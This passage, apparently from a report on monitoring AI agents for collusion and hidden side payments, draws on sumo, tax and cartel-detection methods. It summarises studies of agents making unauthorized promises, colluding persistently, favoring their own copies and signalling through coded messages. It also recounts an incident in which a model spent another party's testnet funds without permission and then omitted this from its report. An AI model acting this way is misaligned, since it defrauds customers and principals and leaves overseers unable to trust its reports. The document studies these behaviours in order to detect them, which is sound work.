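The monitor can choose the window before looking at the data, or choose it using one year's data and test it on the next year's. It can also try every window on each shuffled record, keep the most suspicious result from each, and compare the real record's most suspicious result with those. Measuring the window in opportunities instead of days often works better, because B can't repay A until a suitable tender comes up.

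### Thrown bouts in sumo wrestling

The best-known evidence of deferred repayment comes from sumo, where the next bout between the same two wrestlers is a natural time to look for it. Duggan and Levitt (*Winning Isn't Everything*, 2002) studied more than 32,000 bouts among Japan's top wrestlers between January 1989 and January 2000.

Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings and seven mean a fall, so the eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other. By the researchers' rough estimate, one place is worth $3,000 a year. A wrestler who enters the last bout with seven wins therefore has about $33,000 a year at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins has about $9,000. Both could gain from a deal, as A and B could.

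On the last day, wrestlers who needed a win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear excess on day 11. Over whole tournaments, 26.0% of wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins and 12.2% with seven, though the two would be equally common by chance. A fixed bout turns an even chance into a certain win, so if fixing explains the entire excess, about half of these last-day bouts were fixed.

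The table covers other bouts between the same two wrestlers, before and after one of them needed a win in the final three days. It shows how much that wrestler's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, compared with much earlier bouts.

| Bout | Wrestler had won the bout that mattered | Wrestler had lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Next meeting | −8.2 | −5.6 |
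| Second meeting after | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Those who had won when it mattered did about 10 points worse than before at the next meeting, then recovered. There was no such dip for those who had lost, as expected if their opponents had done them no favor.

Duggan and Levitt calculate that wrestlers gave back about two-thirds of the excess wins at the next meeting. They consider this too little to be the only compensation, because an opponent who gives up an ordinary win for a two-thirds chance of getting one back loses on the exchange. There were rumors of cash payments, but the bout records weren't enough to confirm them.

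### Could the wrestlers just have tried harder?

Extra effort by a wrestler with more to gain could explain the wins, but not the losses when the same two wrestlers next meet. The losses also don't reflect a general tendency for results to reverse, because past results between two wrestlers otherwise had either a positive link with later ones or none.

Two other patterns are also evidence against extra effort as the explanation. The advantage vanished when the opponent was in contention for a tournament prize and so had a strong reason to win. It also vanished in three tournaments held around the time of press reports about match-rigging, although wrestlers still needed their eighth win just as much. This second result is less secure because it depends on only those three tournaments.

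Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 others as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win had a win rate 26 percentage points higher than usual. In bouts that involved a supposedly clean wrestler, the one who needed the win did not do significantly better than usual.

Duggan and Levitt dismiss altruism because losing costs a wrestler about $10,000. Altruism also wouldn't explain the reversal. Gratitude might explain it if a wrestler felt obliged to someone who had gone easy on him. The reversal is therefore good evidence that wrestlers repaid favors, but it doesn't prove that they agreed on repayment in advance.

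Wrestlers seem to have repaid some favors through their stables, the groups in which they live and train. When wrestlers who needed a win got it 10 percentage points more often in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler in the same position was about 3 percentage points more likely to win. A favor between two wrestlers could therefore be repaid between their stablemates. If the companies behind agents A and B each run many agents, a monitor that compares only A with B would miss this kind of repayment, so it should repeat the tests with each company's agents grouped together.

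The evidence for other predictions of repeated-game theory was weaker. Wrestlers won more of the bouts that mattered as they gained experience, which fits the idea that reputation takes time to build. Their success in these bouts fell slightly in their last year, but not by enough to rule out chance. The working paper by Duggan and Levitt reported more such wins between wrestlers who had met often, but the published version found a small opposite effect that was indistinguishable from zero. A monitor should distrust a pattern that depends on the exact form of the regression.

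In 2011, nine years after the study, text messages on wrestlers' phones exposed match-rigging in the sport. But no wrestler could have been convicted on the statistics alone. If half of the crucial last-day bouts were fixed and the rest were even, a third of the wins by wrestlers who needed them were honest. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop from even odds would also require about 200 rematches, and two wrestlers typically met about ten times in the data. The researchers found the pattern by pooling data from hundreds of wrestlers, and a monitor of AI agents would usually have to pool data from many pairs too.

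### AI agents that promise favors

AI agents sometimes offer favors without being told to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which four employees' personal agents divided work among them. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid working with Bob, who had harassed them. One of the two had to work with him, so their agents competed for the other task.

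Of the 180 agents that represented Alice or Carol, 31 offered the other side a favor, such as reviewing work or taking over a project, or wrote that they owed one. No employee had authorized any of these commitments. Claude Opus 5 made offers in 11 of 20 cases and Qwen3.8 Flash in 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol made none.

The offers almost never worked. The other agent cited an offer among its reasons for accepting the unwanted task in only one run. Few offers were explicitly conditional, and Claude Opus 5 mostly pledged its help regardless of who ended up with the task. Taraz and colleagues also found that Qwen's reasoning before an offer was sometimes strategic and sometimes showed that it meant to console or thank the other agent.

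All of this evidence comes from one scenario, which ended half an hour after the deadline for choosing tasks, so nobody could observe whether an agent kept its promise. Still, a monitor can search messages for promised favors and then check whether they were delivered. A promise made before the favor it rewards also identifies the pair of agents and the period to examine, which reduces the risk of mistaking a coincidence for a repayment.

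### Collusion that outlasts the partner

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced agents' partners and cleared agents' memories, both of which are easy with software. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log never fit into the messages they could send. Because agents earned points for correct verdicts, they usually gained by accepting work without the log. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents did this.

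Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair under different conditions. There were 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows the results after the rewards stopped.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told of the change: episodes in which both accepted | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced: acceptances by the remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
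| One agent replaced: acceptances by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped: episodes in which both accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining agent kept accepting work from a newcomer that never accepted its work in return. An agent trading favors should have stopped. In this game, each agent earned points from its own verdicts and didn't depend on its partner's goodwill. Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, whoever their partner was.

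Acceptance still depended partly on who the partner was. After the rewards stopped, GPT-6-Luna accepted 88% of the work when its old partner stayed and 73% when a newcomer took over. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 56%. Telling GPT-6-Luna about the replacement made no difference.

If the rewards continued, collusion often returned. Within five episodes, it formed in 13 of 15 Gemini runs that kept one colluder, compared with 4 of 15 that started with two fresh agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. If a marketplace replaces B but keeps A, collusion may therefore return within a few tenders.

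Clearing part of the agents' memory usually did not stop the collusion. Cahyono separately removed their past messages, private notes and reasons for their verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part. The agents in this experiment kept full transcripts, and all the pairs had been quick to collude, so other agents may stop more easily.

The method is as useful to a monitor as the results. A marketplace with access to A's saved state can run the same tender several times with one thing changed, such as A's memory, which isn't possible with a sumo tournament. It can then compare A with itself instead of having to find similar agents.

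### Agents that favor their own copies

An agent might also help another without expecting repayment, because it regards the other as itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested this in a simulation where models earned credits to pay for their own operation and were shut down if their balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages of work that gave different amounts to itself and to another model.

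In the basic version, the prompt said that the other model would not learn of the choice, so a generous model could not expect anything back. In another version, future partners could see the model's past choices. If generosity rises when choices are public, the likely reason is reputation or the hope of repayment.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own when the prompt called that model its "continuation" or "fork", or said the two had similar goals. Otherwise it valued them less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. It was more generous with credits when its choices were public. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

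Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, and making its choices public had little effect. But when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, it valued credits for its own continuations and forks more highly than credits for other models.

Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter these models' behavior, so the results may not apply to a real marketplace. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries sometimes gave little or no sign of the motive evident in its choices, so a monitor who asked A why it had helped B might learn very little.

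An agent may treat two partners with the same record differently because of how they are labeled. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that described AI users as either helpful or exploitative. The models played a game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. After seeing ten generous exchanges, the models trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $7.30 to a person but $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. Those trained on the helpful descriptions sent about $8.60 to both. The regression for A and B should therefore also control for what A knows about B's identity.

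Every test based on timing can miss an agent's favoritism toward copies of itself. Suppose A and B run on the same model, and A skips tenders whenever it recognizes B as a copy, costing A's principal $2,000 each time. B never repays A, so β is zero, the shuffling test finds no returned favors, and the ledger is blank. B has made no side payment, but the customer and A's principal suffer the same harm as if it had.

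The monitor can instead test whether agents favor others that run on the same model. If agent A skips 30% of tenders when a copy is bidding and 10% when the bidder is a similar rival on another model, the excess is 20 percentage points. Copies may also judge costs the same way and so skip the same tenders for honest reasons. A better test is to hide the bidders' identities in a random half of tenders. Favoritism should shrink when A can't tell who its rival is, while a shared view of costs should have the same effect in both halves.

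Saved copies of A can help separate these motives. The table gives the expected result of each change if A had only one motive:

| Change | A expects repayment | A acts from habit | A favors copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent on another model replaces B | Favors stop | Favors continue | Favors stop |
| A new agent on A's model replaces B | Favors stop | Favors continue | Favors continue |
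| A loses all memory of past dealings | Favors stop | Favors stop | Favors continue |
| A learns that it won't meet B again | Favors stop | Favors continue | Favors continue |

Real agents may have several motives at once. A may also begin a new exchange with B's replacement, so the first few tenders after the change are the most informative. Finally, A may realize it is being tested. In Perrault and Wilder's basic version, GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its responses, and the researchers regard such figures as a minimum.

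## Detecting payments made outside the ledger

B might also pay A in money or data through an off-ledger channel, which is any route by which value reaches an agent or its principal without appearing in the ledger. Even if the monitor can't watch the channel, it can check whether A has more money or data than its recorded dealings can explain, and whether the tender shows signs that A held back from competing.

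### Three places where value can move unseen

The agents' principals may do business with each other. If B's principal overpays A's principal by $3,000 for warehouse space, neither agent's accounts will show it, and A might skip the tender because its principal told it to. To account for such payments, a monitor needs to know who owns each principal and what contracts the principals have with each other.

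An agent may also hold accounts outside the marketplace, with another trading site, a bank or a cloud provider. In CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, a JPMorgan executive compares the spending limits on the company's payment platform to a box drawn around the agent, but a payment to the agent's account elsewhere bypasses the platform and its limits.

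Finally, agents often share an environment, such as storage, a job queue or a pool of computing time. B can leave a useful file where A will read it, or give up its turn so that A's job runs sooner. Agents have already used a shared site for their own purposes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki. The board carried messages rather than payments, but an agent can also deliver data to another agent anywhere the first can write and the second can read.

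### An account that nobody had assigned

A list of each agent's accounts is incomplete if an agent can find others on its own. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes such a case, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On June 26, OpenAI had asked a research model to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy programs on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no market value. Deployment requires a network fee, but OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

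The model searched 362 addresses whose access details were effectively public, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was allowed and decided it was acceptable, partly because the tokens were worthless. It then reported the task as complete without mentioning whose funds it had spent. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own judgment about likely harm instead of getting the account holder's permission.

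When an OpenAI model reportedly used a testnet crypto wallet without consent, a ledger built from the accounts OpenAI had assigned would have shown no spending. The model's own summary would not have revealed the spending either. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* (2026), the model sent no tokens to another wallet and paid only the network's fees. Nobody did it a favor in return, so this was not a side payment.

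OpenAI found the incident on September 25, three months later, after expanding its internal monitoring. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that nobody has identified the wallet's owner, so a victim was unlikely to complain. OpenAI now monitors all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gains live internet access. Monitoring what leaves the agent's environment is a better safeguard than monitoring a list of accounts because it doesn't require knowing which accounts exist.

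### Metering a shared environment

The operator of a shared environment can turn part of it into a ledger by recording what each agent reads, writes and consumes there.

| What the operator meters | Pattern to examine | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes of each file | B writes files that only A reads | A joint project |
| Computing time used, compared with each agent's allotment | A exceeds its allotment whenever B leaves hours idle | The pool offers idle hours to anyone |
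| Places gained and lost in the queue | B often withdraws jobs just ahead of A's | B's customers canceled the work |

Suppose A's allotment is 2,500 GPU-hours a month and it uses 2,900. At $2 an hour, it has received $800 of extra computing time, though no agent transferred anything. The monitor then checks whose idle hours A used. If B released hours on 20 occasions while A and four other agents were waiting, A would have received them about four times by chance. If A received them 15 times, the monitor should find out how the pool assigned them, since perhaps only A's jobs were small enough to fit. If the operator assigns released hours by lottery, B cannot steer them to A.

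Metering works only if each agent has its own credentials, because a shared login doesn't show which agent used it. Even a separate login may not keep identifying the same agent. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. The meter should therefore record the principal as well as the agent, so that a new copy of an agent doesn't start with a clean history. A meter also counts file reads without showing whether the files were useful, and an operator's meter doesn't cover environments run by others.

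### Looking for gains that nobody can explain

Tax investigators face the same problem when someone hides income. They often can't find the payments, so they add up what the person owns and spends. The formula in the IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), a manual for criminal investigators, can be applied to an invented taxpayer as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net worth at the end of the year ($175,000 in assets − $60,000 in debts) | $115,000 |
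| Subtract net worth at the start ($120,000 − $70,000) | −$50,000 |
| Add living expenses and other personal spending | +$40,000 |
| Subtract an inheritance, which is not taxable income | −$15,000 |
| Subtract deductions | −$15,000 |
| Correct taxable income | $75,000 |
| Subtract the income on the tax return | −$45,000 |
| Unreported income | $30,000 |

Investigators value assets at what they cost, so a rise in house prices doesn't look like hidden income.

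A monitor can do a simpler calculation for an agent that controls its own budget:

unexplained gain = increase in resources + spending − recorded receipts

If agent A spent $21,000 over three months and its cash and prepaid services grew by $4,500, it took in $25,500. If the ledger shows receipts of only $22,500, the other $3,000 is unexplained. This check covers more than reconciling recorded balances does, because it counts everything A holds or spends, whatever the source.

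The method detects a hidden payment only when A turns it into something visible, such as a purchase, so it still misses money that stays in an account the monitor doesn't know about. It is also little use if the $3,000 went to A's principal, a company that earns millions, because ordinary errors in the company's accounts would be larger than the payment.

### The safeguards in *Holland v. United States*

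In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction based on this method but warned that it was "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. Over three years, Marion Holland and his wife reported $31,266 in taxable income while their apparent net worth rose by $113,185. They said they had started with about $113,000 in cash.

The government had no direct evidence against this story. It showed instead that the couple had lived through years of hardship while supposedly holding most of the cash, and had once lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. The jury convicted both of evading tax in 1948 but acquitted Holland for the two earlier years.

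The U.S. Supreme Court set out several safeguards that a monitor could adopt:

- **A firm starting point.** The government must establish opening net worth with reasonable certainty. In the worked example, an overlooked $20,000 in cash at the start of the year would reduce the unreported income from $30,000 to $10,000.
- **Checking explanations.** Investigators should follow up leads that they can reasonably check and that would clear the accused. If they don't, the judge may treat the leads as true.
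- **A likely source.** A rise in wealth alone doesn't prove taxable income. The Hollands' hotel was a likely source because its business had apparently grown while reported profits fell to about a quarter of the previous management's.
- **Separate proof of intent.** The government must prove that the taxpayer acted willfully, and can't infer this just from the missing income.
- **A clear account of the method.** The judge should explain its assumptions to the jury, because bare figures on a chart can seem more certain than the evidence behind them.

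The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled in *United States v. Massei* (1958) that proving a likely source is unnecessary if every possible nontaxable source is ruled out. That is a heavy burden, and for a monitor it would mean ruling out every refund, loan and approved gift that could explain A's $3,000.

In *Holland*, the court also recognized that an honest taxpayer may be unable to reconstruct their financial history. An AI agent whose memory has been cleared is in the same position, so its failure to explain a gain is weak evidence against it. If A says the money was a refund from a supplier, the monitor should check with the supplier.

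Following these rules takes a lot of work. In a case the IRS cites as an example of thoroughness, an investigator contacted 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders to establish one person's opening net worth.

### Tracing a windfall through Indian business groups

A monitor can also look for hidden transfers by tracking what happens to unexpected profits. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, did this for Indian business groups, in which one family controls several companies but is entitled to a different share of each one's profits. A family with a 10% share in one company and 60% in another gains 50 rupees by moving 100 rupees from the first to the second. The first company's outside shareholders bear most of the loss from this kind of transfer, which economists call tunneling.

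The researchers didn't look for the transfers themselves. They estimated how much profit each company should have made from the fortunes of its industry:

predicted profit = company's assets × average return on assets of other companies in the industry

If a company has assets of 1,000 rupees and its industry's return rises from 10% to 12%, its profit should rise by 20 rupees. A smaller rise suggests that money has left the company. If profits then rise at a sister company in another industry, the money may have gone there.

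The data covered about 18,600 annual company results from 1989 to 1999. When predicted profit rose by one rupee, actual profit rose by 1.05 rupees at independent companies but only 0.75 at group companies. The shortfall was smaller where directors, often the family or its friends, owned more shares.

Some of the missing money seemed to reappear at other companies in the same group. A company earned 0.011 rupees more for each extra rupee of predicted profit elsewhere in its group. The average company belonged to a group of 15, so the group as a whole gained about 0.165 rupees, or 61% of the 0.27 rupees missing from the company with the windfall. The money also seemed to flow in one direction. Windfalls spread through the group only when they occurred at companies where directors owned little. Mutual insurance between sister companies would not normally produce that pattern.

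Bertrand and colleagues found no signs of tunneling in operating profits, which cover sales, materials, energy and wages, but did find them in the remaining items, such as interest and written-off debts. They concluded that manipulated trade prices were not an important route for tunneling. A price screen would therefore have missed most of any tunneling that occurred.

But Siegel and Choudhury (2012) reversed the main finding in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*. They argue that group companies tended to do more complex production, while many independent companies mostly resold finished goods. When demand rises, a manufacturer's costs rise more than a reseller's, so its profit grows less even if nobody takes any money. They also found that the earlier database had left out companies that later failed, while their sample for the same years had over 47,000 observations. After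 allowing for these differences, they found no evidence that most groups were taking money from outside shareholders, though they accept that a minority did.

Higher costs can explain why group companies kept less of a windfall, but not why their sister companies gained. But the evidence that money flowed toward companies in which the family had more at stake is weaker than it looks, because it relies on ownership records with serious gaps. Siegel and Choudhury got materially different results when they reran the regressions with ownership data from the period, so the 0.75 figure is not a reliable measure of theft.

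The design may suit AI agents better, because a marketplace can record their costs in detail. Suppose a cloud provider's price cut should raise B's profit by $10,000. B's profit rises by only $7,000, while A, which doesn't use that provider, earns an unexpected $3,000. One such episode could be a coincidence. If the same pattern follows most of B's windfalls and none of A's, the monitor has good reason to investigate. It should compare B with agents that do the same kind of work, and keep the records of agents that have shut down.

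### Looking for the favor instead of the payment

Sometimes the payment leaves no trace but the favor does. Competition authorities use screens on bids, prices and market shares for this purpose. One of the simplest bid screens is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids ÷ average bid

Honest bidders have different costs, so their bids should differ. Cartel members often submit losing bids just above the bid they have chosen to win, which can leave the bids unusually close together. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures this spread. It is 0.097 for bids of $90,000, $97,000, $104,000 and $113,000, but only 0.019 for bids of $108,000, $111,000, $112,000 and $113,000.

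*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) reports this measure for competitive tenders in several markets. The median was 0.101, and 5% of the tenders were below 0.039. If a monitor's own market resembled those, a cutoff of 0.039 would flag one competitive tender in 20, and a cutoff of 0.071 would flag one in four.

Repetition strengthens the evidence. If 5% of honest tenders fall below 0.039, and tenders are independent, an honest group of bidders would fall below it in at least five of ten tenders only about once in 16,000 cases. But the tenders may not be independent. Bids for a standard product are always close together, and agents that run on the same model may calculate similar prices without any agreement.

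Screens become more accurate when a program combines several of them. Idowu and colleagues review a 2022 study that compared such programs on past cartel cases. Measures of how bids were spread and how winners rotated reliably separated collusive tenders from competitive ones. Another study that year found that programs trained in one country could work well in others. A third, from 2023, improved detection when only some of the bidders were colluding. All of this evidence comes from cartels that people ran and authorities discovered, so accuracy could be lower for AI agents.

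The screen may also miss A's favor. Suppose competition would have produced the four more varied bids, with A bidding $90,000 and B $97,000. If A stays out, B can raise its bid to $103,000 and still win. The remaining bids have a coefficient of 0.052, which is above the lower cutoff, though the customer pays $13,000 more. To catch this, the monitor has to notice that a capable bidder is missing and compare the winning bid with an estimate of the cost of the work.

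Unnaturally steady market shares are another clue that sellers may be colluding to divide up sales. If A has a 30% chance of winning each of 100 equal tenders a quarter, its share should typically vary by about 4.6 percentage points. It would stay between 29% and 31% for four quarters in a row by chance only about once in 230 cases. Long contracts could also keep shares steady without any collusion. In electricity markets, regulators also watch for prices that bunch together and for several producers holding back capacity at once.

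### What principals could disclose

A marketplace could require principals to list their owners, their agents and their agents' outside accounts, and to report large contracts with other participants' principals. B's principal would then have to declare the overpriced warehouse contract or make a false statement. Bidders for public contracts often certify that they have not consulted competitors about their bids. Idowu and colleagues note that these certificates don't prevent secret contact but make prosecution easier, because a false certificate can itself be an offense.

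A principal can't disclose spending it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took three months to learn what its model had spent. Existing law may also require little disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover incidents like those OpenAI had been reporting, and that voluntary disclosure was limited.

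Privacy limits how far a monitor can check these statements. A company's bank records reveal its customers, prices and staff costs, most of which have nothing to do with a tender. Even the US tax authority may use methods like the net-worth calculation to search for unreported income only if it already has a reasonable indication that some exists. A marketplace has no general power to demand bank records, but it can make consent to an audit a condition of trading. An independent auditor could then answer a narrow question, such as whether one principal paid another more than $1,000 in the month around a tender, and keep the rest of the records confidential.

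Records are harder to obtain across national borders. If A's principal uses a bank in one country, B's principal uses a bank in another, and the marketplace operates from a third, there may be no single authority that can compel disclosure of all the records. One country's privacy law may also forbid a disclosure that another country's law requires. The monitor may then have only the outcome of the tender and whatever the principals agreed to share when they joined.

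## Testing whether a flagged transfer was a payment

B's purchase of computing time at $5 an hour is unusual, and so is A's absence from the tender. Neither fact shows that one paid for the other, since B may be a careless buyer and A may have been busy. Before calling the $3,000 a side payment, an investigator has to establish four things:

| To establish | Evidence against A and B | What could undermine it |
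|---|---|---|
| A favor | A usually bids for such contracts, had spare capacity, and gave up about $2,000 in expected profit | A lacked a qualification that the customer required |
| A transfer | B paid $2,800 to $3,150 more than the benchmark range | The price included priority access to A's processors |
| A link | B accepted the price because A had stayed out | B pays other sellers just as much |
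| No better explanation | B had cheaper quotes and no deadline, and the tender's rules forbade the arrangement | B's principal ordered the purchase for a reason it wrote down at the time |

The link is usually the hardest to prove. Statistical tests of repayment can show that A and B help each other more often than chance would predict, but one event can follow another for unrelated reasons. The marketplace needs less proof to ask B for an explanation than to expel it, because a mistaken expulsion does more harm.

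### Replaying B's decision with one fact changed

Rerunning an agent with one thing changed can help reveal why it does favors, and it can also test a single purchase. The investigator takes the logged prompt that B's model was given when it decided to buy, including the instructions, messages and notes, changes one fact, and runs the model again many times.

The choice of fact matters. Deleting the tender from B's records would also delete the contract B won, and perhaps its reason for needing computing time. A better edit keeps the contract and changes only which rival stayed out. Suppose the replays produce these results:

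| Version of B's prompt | B accepts $5 an hour |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 of 50 |
| A has a different name throughout | 43 of 50 |
| A bid and lost, while another supplier, C, stayed out | 6 of 50 |

B hardly reacts to a change in A's name but reacts strongly to whether A stayed out, which is good evidence of a link between the transfer and A staying out. If the name change had made the difference instead, B would be favoring A for some other reason.

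The investigator can also express the effect in dollars. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how strongly a marketing cue influences an AI shopping agent by the price premium that the cue can offset. Suppose B accepts half the time at $5.10 when A stayed out, and half the time at $2.20 when C stayed out. A's absence is then worth $2.90 an hour to B, or $2,900 for the whole purchase, which is close to the amount of the hidden transfer. The shopping agents in that study also strongly favored options near the top of a list, so the investigator should shuffle the order of B's quotes.

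B may have decided several steps before it paid. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that reruns an agent's steps to find the one that caused a bad outcome. It looks for the last step at which letting the agent choose again still changes the result. For B, that step might be the comparison of quotes, so replaying only the payment would reveal nothing. Shah tested the method on small artificial cases with known causes.

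Using replay to test suspicious trades in this way is a proposal. No published trial appears to have tried it, though researchers have replayed agents' reactions to messages and swapped agents' partners in other tasks.

### The closest published test

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used replay to look for coded messages. If a message contains a code, its intended recipient should react to the exact wording, while an outsider should react only to the meaning.

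The experiment used a simulated auction with three sellers and three buyers, all run by a DeepSeek model. Sellers could post one message an hour for the other sellers to read. In some markets, one seller signaled its partner to hold its price by starting a message with S, or to lower its price by starting with L. The messages were otherwise bland remarks about the market.

Denamganaï then replayed the partner's logged prompts with the message reworded but its meaning kept. An outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions and notes, received the same two versions. For each agent, the test measures how far its choices shifted between lowering, holding, raising and withdrawing its price:

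change = ½ × sum over the four choices of |share with original wording − share with new wording|

gap = partner's change − outsider's change

If the partner lowers its price in 80% of replays with the original wording and 20% of those with the new wording, and keeps it the same in the rest, its change is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracted the change that random variation alone would produce. The table shows the results for five kinds of market, with ten markets of each kind and 40 replayed hours. An AI monitor also read every seller's messages.

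| Market | Gap | Markets the AI monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward, one states its plans openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward and uses the code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Code plus openly stated plans | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The replay test separated the markets with a code from those without one. The AI monitor flagged more honest markets than markets with only the code, and never named the colluding pair. Another monitor read only the messages of the seller sending the code, and found nothing in any of the 50 markets.

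Some of the nine flags in honest markets may have been correct. "No collusion" meant that the experiment gave no pair a reason to collude, but the other sellers still talked openly about price floors. The auction came from *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), which found that sellers coordinated more when they could message each other, although nobody had told them to.

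A more serious weakness for detecting side payments is that the replay test found nothing when the pair colluded through a shared reward and sent neutral messages. B could likewise overpay A through an ordinary invoice with no code, so an investigator has to change the facts behind the trade as well as the wording. The test also misses codes that depend on a message's meaning, such as a remark about the weather that signals a price cut. The code in the experiment was an easy one, because Denamganaï wrote it, scripted the sender and told the partner what to do.

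### Special terms without a deal

Agents can treat a partner differently without any payment. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. The group name alone typically produced about 2 points of favoritism. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the shared history added roughly 3.5 to 8 more points, and the effect extended to strangers with the same group name.

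These agents had made no deal and were copying how they had seen their group behave. When Chen wrote a history in which the group favored outsiders, the favoritism reversed. If B gives A better terms because of their shared history, the investigator should therefore run another replay with a partner that has an equally friendly history but did B no favor. The investigator should also leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, since rewriting it in plain prose eliminated the history effect in one model.

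Other labels may have no effect. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed finished negotiations and asked models what the other side wanted most. Describing that side as senior or junior made no difference to the models' accuracy, but altering the models' own interests changed it by 15 percentage points. A replay must therefore keep B's goals and budget fixed. However, the study measured what models inferred, not the prices they would accept.

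Swapping the partner can also miss a real deal. In Cahyono's experiment on agents that checked each other's code, a colluder often kept accepting work after a newcomer replaced its partner. Similarly, B might have started overpaying A as a reward and then carried on with anyone. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets but abandoned them because fresh agents did not price competitively. An investigator should check that a fresh copy of B, with no history, would normally refuse $5. If the copy accepts, B's acceptance is only weak evidence of a deal with A.

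### Making one side break the apparent deal

Another way to test for a link is to stop one side's contribution and see whether the other responds. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did this with simulated agents that set prices or traded an asset. They copied a running market, forced an agent in one copy to depart from its usual behavior for one period, and compared its rival's later choices in the two copies.

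Suppose two sellers both charge $1.81 and the researchers force one down to $1.63. If the other also drops to $1.63, its response is 1. But a seller that maximizes only its current profit would also cut its price somewhat. In this market, its response would be between 0.29 and 0.44, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

| Pricing agents | Profit (0 = competitive, 1 = cartel) | Response to a price cut | Did cutting the price pay? |
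|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning programs known to punish | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Small language model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model trained against a rival that undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

The two language models earned the same high profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only one made undercutting unprofitable, and that result appeared in only four of nine training runs. Of nine language models without such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

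For A and B, the investigator could copy the marketplace, make B pay the fair price of $2 in one copy, and see whether A enters the next tender. A might enter just because it has lost income and needs work. To allow for this, the investigator can cut A's income from an unrelated customer by the same $3,000 in another copy. The results would suggest a deal only if A is more likely to bid when B stops overpaying than when it loses the other customer's money.

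That control is important. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) found that when the rival could see the price cut, ordinary profit-seeking accounted for a third to a half of what a simpler test counted as punishment. It also found that agents that kept the same partner charged more than agents with changing partners, even when they couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a cut.

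A lack of punishment therefore doesn't clear A and B. It is even weaker evidence of innocence if their deal covered a single tender, because once both have done their part, neither has anything left to withhold. The test works better for a series of favors.

### Offers, promises and actions

A message offering to pay for a favor would be strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that anyone paid. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measured talk and action separately in teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. An AI judge scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers measured actions by regret, the reward an agent missed by not making its best choice:

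regret = best reward available, given the others' actions − reward earned

coalition advantage = average regret of the others − average regret of the suspected pair

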